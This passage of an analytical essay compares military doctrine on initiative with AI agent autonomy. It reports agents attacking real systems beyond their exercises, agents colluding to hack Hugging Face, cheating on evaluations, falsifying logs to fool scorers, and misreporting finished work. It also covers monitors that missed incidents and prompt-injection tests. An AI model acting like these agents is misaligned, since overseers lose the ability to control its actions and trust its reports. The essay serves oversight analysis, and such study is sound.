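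$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand agents spread the risk no better than ten independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. The average number of mistakes stays the same, but the company has many quiet days and a few terrible ones.

Both sets of incidents contain signs that AI agents tend to act alike. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. At OpenAI, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. The 90% figure probably exaggerates how alike the agents were, because they were also urging each other on, much as the sound of gunfire drew Prussian units to Spicheren, and because the agents on the board were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched.

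### Whether agents stay within intent

German doctrine let an officer depart from his mission if his superior would have wanted him to. Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged what its superiors wanted because it lacked information. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer order might have helped the model, as it probably would have helped Kameke.

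It would have done less for the others. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. Like François at Stallupönen, who knew the plan and fought regardless, OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined the attack anyway.

Incidents cannot show how common such behavior is. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free up space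 in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file another team was still using. On the invoice ladder, the deletion was a bad subtask within an assigned task.

The table gives some of the results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies the earlier formula for when initiative is worthwhile, treating every run without cheating as a good choice. It gives the ratio of harm from a cheating run to benefit from an honest run above which the agent would do more harm than good overall.

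| Model | Runs with cheating | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 124 times the benefit |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 90 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 23 times |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12 times |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.4 times |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.96 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.6 times |

The last column makes all the models look better than they are, since an agent can avoid cheating and still do useless work. Real tasks may also tempt agents to cheat more or less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do. But the models' results vary so widely that whether an agent can be trusted with initiative depends on the model, and it would be reckless to give the worst one as much freedom as is sensible for the best. Even the best model would cheat eight times a day at a company that gave it 1,000 such tasks a day.

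The British government's AI Security Institute tested somewhat older models on hacking exercises. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to prove that models have improved. CyberScoop reports that cheating did not depend on a model's capability and that the researchers blame training techniques. If so, greater capability alone won't stop the cheating, and developers will have to train models not to cheat.

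There is less evidence about everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness and rated only 3.4% of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so the collection, like a list of famous battles, can't show how often initiative goes wrong.

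### Punishment without a career

A junior officer who considers disobeying has to think about how he might be punished. A company can retrain or replace a model, but this changes how later copies behave and may not deter the one at work now. The closest thing to a threat is a warning in the model's instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating.

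A warning can also encourage concealment. Under ExploitGym's instructions, agents would fail if they used anything except the specified flaw. Many of OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to check their transcripts for this, although OpenAI had not built such a check. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, nearly always to fool the scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

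The threat of failure also did not deter agents that had already given up on passing. Some of OpenAI's agents thought they had disqualified themselves by seeing a forbidden answer. Other agents recruited them for experiments that would probably end their runs, arguing that the recruits had nothing to lose. Sponeck's death sentence, by contrast, could frighten other German generals because they still had careers and lives to protect.

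German officers had to report their departures from orders and answer for them. Agents' reports of their own conduct are less dependable. CyberScoop reports that when the British institute's researchers challenged models about breaking the rules, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Responsibility therefore has to stay with the people who set an agent to work or gave it access. A rule that only humans may originate tasks helps a little, because there is always a named person from whom to start tracing responsibility.

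### Strangers who give orders

An officer normally knows who his superiors are. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested whether AI agents do. In February 2026 they set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging channels. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, an email account and a virtual computer on which it could run almost any command. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

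The agents obeyed people who did not own them, gave away sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to each other. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent owned by someone else, then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. After the researcher approved this twice, the agent cut off its own access to the mailbox without properly checking that the secret was gone.

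The study by Shapira and colleagues is good evidence that an agent may mistake the last person who spoke to it for its owner, at least in a careless setup with early-2026 models. The researchers ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against exposing agents to untrusted people. They looked for whether such failures exist and did not measure how often they happen.

In a month-long 2025 contest held with the British institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make agents based on 22 models misbehave, and about 3.4% of them (62,000) succeeded. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A message that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, whereas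 a forged order in wartime usually deceives only one headquarters.

Loyalty can be misdirected too. OpenAI's agents wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", and some gave up their own chance of passing to do so. In an army, loyalty to comrades helps the commander as long as the unit shares his goals. These agents were loyal to each other in a project their developer had not approved, so they resembled the Kwantung Army's staff more than Ney at Jena. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior. The investigation did not cover how training had shaped them.

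### The low cost of asking

Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents started tasks on their own. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it lets agents schedule their own jobs. But the agents made little use of this, and people initiated most of what the agents did. They kept requesting detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act autonomously.

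Unlike a battalion commander on the Western Front, an agent can send a question instantly and wait without getting tired, coming under fire or looking indecisive. Waiting burdens the owner, who has to answer and may get the result later. Shapira and colleagues spent several days refining one seemingly simple instruction, to check email and respond when appropriate, because the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered.

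An agent also needs someone to ask and a way to stop. Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run without human involvement, and the version of Opus 4.6 that could not abort its exercise continued into other people's systems. At OpenAI, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. A German officer could recommend a new mission, but an agent that cannot report that its task is hopeless can only fail or improvise.

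### What owners can do that generals could not

At Sponeck's trial, nobody could establish whether he had broken radio contact on purpose. The investigators at OpenAI, by contrast, had the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents overstepped or deceived their users, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all of them, although an agent that had erased its traces would be less likely to appear on the list.

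Records help stop an agent only if somebody reads them in time. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they relied on AI agents for the analysis, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

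AI agents are also easier to retrain than officers. The Royal Navy needed about 20 years to change how its captains behaved, while a developer can correct every copy of a model in its next version. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was off limits, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause. The newer models also did harm only after writing, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on real systems.

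Owners can also limit what an agent can reach, whereas no army could give a captain a rifle that fired only at permitted targets. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But both companies mistakenly thought they had isolated their agents.

### What a human-only rule would have prevented

People had assigned the original task in each of these incidents, and human approval did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused some of its evaluations in early July, after heavy activity by agents caused an outage and led to a security investigation. It approved a restart on July 7, and the attacking agents came from the runs that followed.

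The harm came from steps the agents chose for themselves. Anthropic found that each of its models was still trying to finish its exercise and had no goals beyond it. A rule that only humans may start tasks, but that lets agents choose subtasks, would therefore have allowed all four incidents. The instructions had not named the systems in scope, so limiting where the models could look would have addressed the problem more directly.

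The Hugging Face attack is less clear-cut. An agent that broke in to learn how its own exercise would be scored was arguably pursuing a subtask, however badly chosen. But agents also gave each other assignments. While one coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents took on work that could not help their own exercise and might ruin it. No person had started those tasks, and an auditor tracing them back would have found another agent with no authority to assign them.

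A strict version of the rule would thus have forbidden part of the coordination that made the attack possible. The clause in Microsoft's draft code that gives messages from other AI systems no authority by default would have forbidden it too. But a ban would probably not have been enough, since these agents were already ignoring an explicit limit. OpenAI would have had to block the messages in software, which it thought it had done by isolating the agents.

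These cases show that the rule also needs a limit on subtasks, because an agent can do serious damage on an assignment that a person started for good reasons. They don't show that the rule is useless. Nobody had given the agents permission to choose their own tasks, so the harm the rule is mainly meant to prevent had little chance to occur. All the incidents also took place in hacking tests, where the companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

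### Which military lessons carry over

The warning about judging by results is the lesson from junior officers that best applies to AI agents. Automated training can repeat the mistake of François's superiors if it rewards a model for passing a test without checking how it passed. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. Orbach found a similar pattern among Japanese officers. Giving subordinates less freedom where a mistake could spread also applies to agents, and is more important for them because copies can fail together.

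The German rule that failing to act was worse than choosing the wrong action should be reversed when an agent can easily reach a person. An agent whose instructions no longer fit should usually stop and ask, except in emergencies that its owner has described in advance. The duty to report afterward still makes sense, but owners should check the report against the logs. Shared doctrine also needs a safeguard, such as review by a different model.

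Owners also have to build trust in AI agents differently. An army learned over years which captains had good judgment, and it learned little about one captain from its experience with another. Testing one copy of a model reveals a great deal about all the others, so an owner can learn in a week what might take an army a decade. The results can become outdated when the developer releases a new version, so an owner who grants freedom based on them should be ready to withdraw it until somebody has repeated the tests.

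Courts-martial, honor and the fear of death have no useful equivalent for an AI agent. Armies relied on these restraints because commanders could not watch every captain or control what he did with his weapons. Owners can watch an agent more closely and control more of what it does with its access, but only if they pay for the monitoring and maintain the access limits.

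## What AI companies now let their agents start

In September and October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a personal assistant that keeps working while its user does something else. Just a year earlier, in 2025, an OpenAI developer said that users initiated every task the company's agents did. The companies now let agents prepare a lot of work that nobody requested. They mostly still require a person's approval for payments, deletions and sensitive messages, but the evidence on how people use such approvals is not encouraging.

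### From morning briefings to ongoing responsibilities

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse on September 25, 2025, to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. Once a day, Pulse went through a user's past chats and, if the user agreed, their email and calendar. It researched overnight whatever seemed relevant and presented the results as cards in the morning. The user had not asked for that particular research, but Pulse could only show the results, not act on them. OpenAI wrote at the time that it eventually wanted systems that would also take helpful actions without being asked.

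Google tried something similar that December with CC, a Google Labs experiment that reads a user's email, calendar and files and sends a plan for the day each morning. CC leaves the decision to act to the user. Google's coding agent Jules also began scanning code for possible improvements and suggesting them to developers, who decide whether Jules should start work on them.

OpenClaw, the open-source software whose agents check every 30 minutes whether anything needs attention, had looser limits and became popular in early 2026. People ran it on their own machines, so no company decided what its agents could start. OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and chief executive Sam Altman said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents.

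OpenAI's own workspace agents for businesses are more restricted. They can start on a schedule or a trigger. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, they need human approval by default for any action that changes something in another system, although whoever builds the agent can alter that setting. In August, OpenAI was also testing a persistent mode for its coding tool, Codex.

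Meta's Muse followed on September 8, OpenAI's Dots on September 29 and Anthropic's Claude Duet on October 21. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan.

### What Dots, Duet and Muse may begin

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer, starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and can work in any app the user connects. The user can give a dot a goal to work on between conversations, but it can also start work without one. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) recalls setting up a dot and then receiving notifications about things it had noticed "without having to input anything else".

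The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* show roughly what the company lets a dot start on its own. A dot may notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It may also discover that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and check the store's price-match policy. The dot starts this investigation itself, but it only proposes the refund request until the user agrees, starting it "once you approve".

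Another of OpenAI's examples is lower on the invoice ladder. A dot that has helped someone set up a small business can keep looking for leads as the business grows. Pursuing new customers was on the bottom rung for the design studio's agent because nobody had asked it to. Here the owner has given a standing instruction, but one so broad that the owner could not have described which prospects would prompt the dot to act.

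Users choose what their dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Purchases are more tightly controlled. Ortiz reports that American subscribers can buy things within ChatGPT using a feature called Wallet, but must approve the purchases. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, at first struggled to see what was new, having already connected AI to documents and a calendar and automated recurring tasks. After a few days, Hoeijmakers concluded that the product moves people from talking to an AI to giving it responsibilities.

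Duet does less by itself. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) says it sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected apps, then watches those apps during the day and writes only when something needs attention. Anthropic's intended customer is very similar to the studio with the €4,000 invoice. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Duet can look for unpaid invoices and draft reminders without waiting for a prompt.

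*Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two checks that Duet must then pass. The user sees a card showing the proposed action, its destination and its content, and approves or refuses the action. An automated check outside the model doing the work assesses whether the action matches what the user intended. Nothing Duet reads on a web page can answer the card for the user. Payments and new accounts need approval every time. Even with the user's approval, Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account. Background routines follow the same rules.

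Duet may be able to send some messages without the user's approval. Anthropic promises that Duet checks with users before it acts on their behalf, but Pogorelec lists approval for "potentially sensitive messages", not for all messages. If software classifies which messages are sensitive, it also determines when the user is asked. A polite reminder to a late customer could reasonably be classified either way.

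It is less clear whether Muse chooses its own tasks. Shao groups it with the other two as an assistant that keeps working when its user steps away, and says such assistants combine information from email, calendars and other apps. But an agent can work in the background all night and still only be doing a task its user assigned.

| Product | Released | What can set it to work | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
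| ChatGPT Pulse | September 2025 | The time of day; it picks the topics | Schedule or trigger |
| Google's CC and Jules suggestions | December 2025 | A daily briefing; possible improvements in code | Proposal |
| OpenClaw | Popular from early 2026 | Its own check every 30 minutes | Standing instruction |
| Workspace agents | Early 2026 | A schedule or event that somebody set up | Schedule or trigger |
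| Muse | September 2026 | A user's task, continued in the background | Assigned task, possibly lower |
| Dots | September 2026 | A goal, or something it notices | Proposal or standing instruction, depending on settings |
| Claude Duet | October 2026 | Something it notices in connected apps | Proposal, with drafts prepared beforehand |

A rule that lets only humans start tasks, but lets agents propose them, would permit most of what Duet does. It would rule out the dot that looks for leads, unless the owner approved each search.

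### When an interruption is worth it

An agent that looks for its own work has to decide each time whether to stay silent, ask or act. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the standard way to decide in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read incoming email and offered to arrange any meeting a message seemed to propose. It estimated how likely the user was to want this and compared the expected benefit with the expected disruption to the user.

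A simplified version uses three amounts. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the task done, $b$ the benefit if they do, $c$ the harm of doing it when they don't, and $i$ the cost of interrupting them with a question. If staying silent is worth zero, the alternatives are worth

$$\text{ask} = pb - i, \qquad \text{act} = pb - (1-p)c.$$

Asking is better than silence when $p > i/b$, meaning the expected benefit outweighs the burden of the interruption. Acting without asking is better than asking when $p > 1 - i/c$.

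Suppose that a useful reminder saves the studio's owner 20 minutes, a mistaken one takes 60 minutes to fix, and a question takes up two minutes of the owner's time. The agent should ask if it is more than 10% sure that the owner wants the reminder, and should send it without asking only if it is about 97% sure. If the owner is in a meeting and a question is as disruptive as losing ten minutes, the agent should be at least 50% sure before asking, but needs to be only about 83% sure to send the reminder without asking. At 15 minutes, both thresholds are 75%, and beyond that asking is never the best choice.

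The more people dislike interruptions, the stronger the case for letting the agent act without asking. A company that measures annoyance carefully but little else will tend to remove its own approval gates. This calculation doesn't separately count the value to users of having made the decision themselves, and it assumes that they read the approval request.

The rule is easy to write down, but the difficulty of testing how well an agent follows it is probably the main obstacle to using it. A developer can see whether a user accepted an agent's suggestion, but not whether the user would have welcomed help when the agent stayed silent. A dismissed suggestion is also ambiguous, since the idea may have been bad or the user may have been on the phone. Old records of what people did without the agent don't show how they would have responded to it. Simulations like those of Oh and colleagues avoid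 the problem, but only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

A company with millions of users could fairly test whether its agent's suggestions help them by randomly withholding some and comparing how users fare over the following weeks. But the easiest measure is how often people open the app, and an agent can raise that figure by interrupting them more.

### How much of this was competition

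Dots came out 21 days after Muse, and Duet came out 22 days after Dots. No company builds such a product in three weeks, so rivalry can explain the timing of these releases better than the decisions to build the products.

OpenAI had announced its direction with Pulse a year earlier and had hired Steinberger seven months before Dots. Anthropic was moving the same way. Shao notes that Anthropic's Claude Tag tool, introduced in June, can follow discussions on Slack and return to unresolved tasks. In September, Anthropic also let Claude continue assignments after users closed their laptops. By then, OpenClaw's popularity had shown everyone that people wanted such agents, so even the earlier plans weren't wholly independent of each other.

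Shao nevertheless thinks Duet's launch "may be partly defensive", because Duet lets subscribers hand over more daily tasks without switching to a rival. Anthropic opened a research preview with a waiting list for American subscribers on two plans, and had not disclosed what it would charge afterward. That fits Shao's view, but a company short of computing capacity might have launched the same way, and Anthropic had acknowledged in April that rapid growth was straining its systems.

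On October 21, the day Anthropic announced Duet, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Muse had gained over 10 million users across the US and Canada in its first six weeks, according to Shao. About 2.5 million of them used it on a typical day. People may set up an agent well before they trust it, but these numbers give Meta's competitors a reason to hurry if they hope to be the first place people turn when they need something done.

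Altman publicly promoted Dots as a convenience. At its launch, he called it "an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. He told Ortiz that OpenAI started with its Pro plan because the feature needs a lot of computing power, and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. Samir Ahmed, who led the work, said more efficient models allowed OpenAI to extend Dots to the Plus plan at no extra charge. By this account, the cost of computing held Dots back more than any principle about who should start tasks.

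Cost also limits Duet. Its background checks count against the user's ordinary Claude allowance, so it checks connected accounts only every few hours. This unintentionally limits how much work an agent can find for itself, and the limit will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

Regulatory approvals also briefly delayed Dots for subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, who had to wait until December. OpenAI's larger business customers got Dots by default from November 18, unless an administrator opted out. A year earlier, an organization would have had to look for self-starting agents to make them available to its staff. Ortiz reports that the business customers can try Dots free through January 13, and suspects that OpenAI hopes they will get hooked.

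Competition has pushed companies in a safer direction in at least one respect. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer modes in which a second AI system, instead of the user, checks an agent's actions. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared these modes by hiding malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in Anthropic's mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking may not last, since Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI had updated its system by the time the results came out. But advertising such results gives competitors a reason to improve their own.

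### Privacy, annoyance and control

Much of the mail these assistants read comes from people other than the user, who never agreed to let an AI system read it. Anthropic relies mostly on technical safeguards to address this. According to Pogorelec, Duet never receives passwords, browser cookies or sign-in tokens, and a separate classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. Duet has instructions never to share credentials, full card numbers or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. It needs explicit consent to share health and financial details, though an instruction to send them can count as consent.

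These measures target leaks and do less to limit how much the assistant collects. If a user disconnects an app, Duet keeps what it has already stored in memory until the user resets it. Anthropic concedes that its checks may miss sensitive information during the preview, and that criminals could imitate the form where users enter passwords.

The companies respond to the complaint that agents are annoying by promising restraint. Duet is supposed to message users only when something needs attention. Pogorelec quotes Anthropic as calling approval fatigue "a serious issue" because too many requests teach people to approve them without thinking. The remedy is to send fewer requests, so agents take more actions without asking.

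People worry most about losing control when an agent speaks in their name. Anthropic drew many objections when it announced that Claude could draft and send Gmail messages, as the title of TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* suggests. Anthropic said in the same announcement, "You control when it needs your approval," and the settings do give users that control. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that users can choose for each kind of action whether Claude may always do it, must ask first or may never do it. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* confirms that Claude asks before sending unless someone changes this setting.

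But that someone may be an employer. According to Tom's Guide, on plans for teams and large organizations, the account owner decides whether members can let Claude send email without asking each time. People can also grant permissions before they know what those permissions will cover. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user or workspace can set general defaults for reading and acting before connecting a particular app. A person who chose permissive defaults with a shopping list in mind might connect a work calendar months later and forget that they apply.

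OpenAI and others can fairly reply that people who dislike this can leave the agent off or pause it. Ortiz also mentions a new activity view, where users can watch, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background. This works well for users who look at it, but people mostly hand over work so that they don't have to watch it.

### Whether people read what they approve

The best evidence on approval habits comes from coding agents, which people have used the longest. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users before running a command that might change something. Anthropic says users approve 97% of these requests. The figure was 93% when it first released auto mode, an automated alternative to asking, as Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* noted at the time. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of requests refused has fallen from 7% to 3%.

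A high approval rate could mean that the agent seldom proposes anything bad. To test whether people would catch a bad proposal, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

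Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they stopped. Using both checks would therefore have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review at this level of attention would have added about half a percentage point.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic also benefits when users let its agents run longer,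 and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

Users' settings support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on how anyone designed a test. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. As one would expect of people who face sixty approvals a day, users were replacing them with a single general permission.

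People become more permissive with agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, the share was over 40%, as Resilient Cyber also notes. Some of this trust is justified, because experienced users know what the tool does well. They also interrupted it a little more often than beginners did, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, which works only while someone is watching.

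The companies have responded by changing who approves an agent's actions. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps, where an automated check would allow safe actions and block risky ones. OpenAI has been more conservative with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes three permission levels. By default, the agent asks before doing anything outside its own storage area. Auto-review lets an AI system decide when to ask, and full access removes the restrictions.

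Users have been removing approval gates on individual steps, and Anthropic has good evidence that many of the remaining ones offered little protection. Gates on a few serious actions, such as payments, have survived the first months of the personal assistants. These are easier to keep because they require much less attention, but most users have not yet had time to tire of them.

People seem to pay attention when asked what an agent should work on. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Part of the gap exists because plans are more likely than routine commands to contain something worth changing, but users who reject two plans in five are clearly reviewing them. Dots and Duet mostly ask for approval later, after the agent has chosen the task and done much of the work.

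## When competitors can keep a rule against self-started tasks

Most of the limits on the new personal assistants are company policies, and a company can drop a policy when a competitor does. That choice depends on how much the company would gain, how much its agents' mistakes would hurt it, and how likely someone is to catch and punish it. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how these factors combine.

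### One round between two companies

Two companies sell AI agents to small businesses, and each has promised that only people will start its agents' tasks. Either could quietly break the promise. Let $g$ be the extra profit from doing so while the other company keeps its word, $c$ the losses that the agents' bad choices would then cause the company itself, $q$ the chance that somebody detects the breach, and $p$ the penalty that follows. (In earlier formulas, $c$ and $p$ stood for other things.) Keeping the promise pays if

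$$g \le c + qp.$$

With $g = 10$, $c = 4$ and $p = 20$, the chance of detection must reach 30%, because 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.

A larger penalty can make up for weak detection, but only if the company can pay it. If the most it could lose is 5, it will break the promise even when detection is certain, since 4 + 5 is less than 10. $c$ also includes only the company's own losses, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's server may do great harm without its owner losing anything.

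As models get better at choosing tasks, $c$ falls. If it drops from 4 to 2, the required chance of detection rises to 40%, so progress makes the rule both less necessary and harder to keep. A company might overestimate its own model and drop the rule too early. Models differed so much in Gray Swan's tests that some companies could easily make this mistake.

### Repeated rounds and delayed discovery

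Companies that compete for years can also punish each other. Suppose a company earns these amounts in each round:

| | Competitor restricts | Competitor delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company restricts | 3 | 1 |
| Company delegates | 5 | 2 |

Whatever the competitor does, delegating earns more in that round, yet if both delegate they get 2 each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each company restricts its agents until it discovers that the other has stopped, and then delegates permanently. A company that cheats earns 5 for the $k$ rounds before its competitor finds out, and 2 in every round after that. If $d$ is what a unit of next round's profit is worth today, then cheating is worth

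$$\frac{5(1-d^k) + 2d^k}{1-d},$$

while steady restraint is worth $3/(1-d)$. Restraint does at least as well when $3 \ge 5 - 3d^k$, or

$$d^k \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $d = 0.9$, a company would stay honest with a delay of up to three rounds (0.9³ is 0.73, but 0.9⁴ is 0.66). The limit rises to seven rounds for a more patient company with $d = 0.95$ and falls to one for a less patient company with $d = 0.8$.

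How soon companies notice that a competitor has broken the rule depends on where its agents work. They can see a new product on the day it launches, but they cannot see whether a competitor's internal research agents have begun choosing their own experiments. Competitors can therefore police a promise about products much more easily than one about internal work.

Mistaken accusations shorten the tolerable delay. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one company wrongly concludes the other has cheated, after which both delegate forever, the longest tolerable delay at $d = 0.9$ falls from three rounds to two. Such mistakes would probably be common under a rule as vague as one about who "really" started a task.

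The 3 for mutual restraint is the most questionable number, because it depends on both companies being better off when neither delegates. That would be true if self-starting agents mainly moved customers from one company to the other, or if an incident at one hurt both. But customers may want the feature enough to spend more overall. If mutual delegation were worth 4 instead of 2, the companies would have no dilemma and would both drop the rule, and only people outside the industry would have a reason to insist on it.

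*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not in the interest of countries or companies to race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Racing, it argues, adds risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, some companies could restrain themselves without any threat from a competitor. The release dates of the personal assistants suggest that AI companies see their own interests differently.

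### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this kind, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

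Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth $se$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway. These balance when $se/\mu = 1/n$, so each team chooses

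$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams at maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a competitor close behind has to give up safety to stay ahead.

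The model leaves out most of what could protect a rule against self-started tasks. Teams choose once, cannot respond to each other and gain nothing from safety, and there are no customers, courts or inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, including a race that unfolds over time. A company deciding whether its agents may start tasks also faces competition with no fixed end, and if it drops the restriction, it can restore it the next month.

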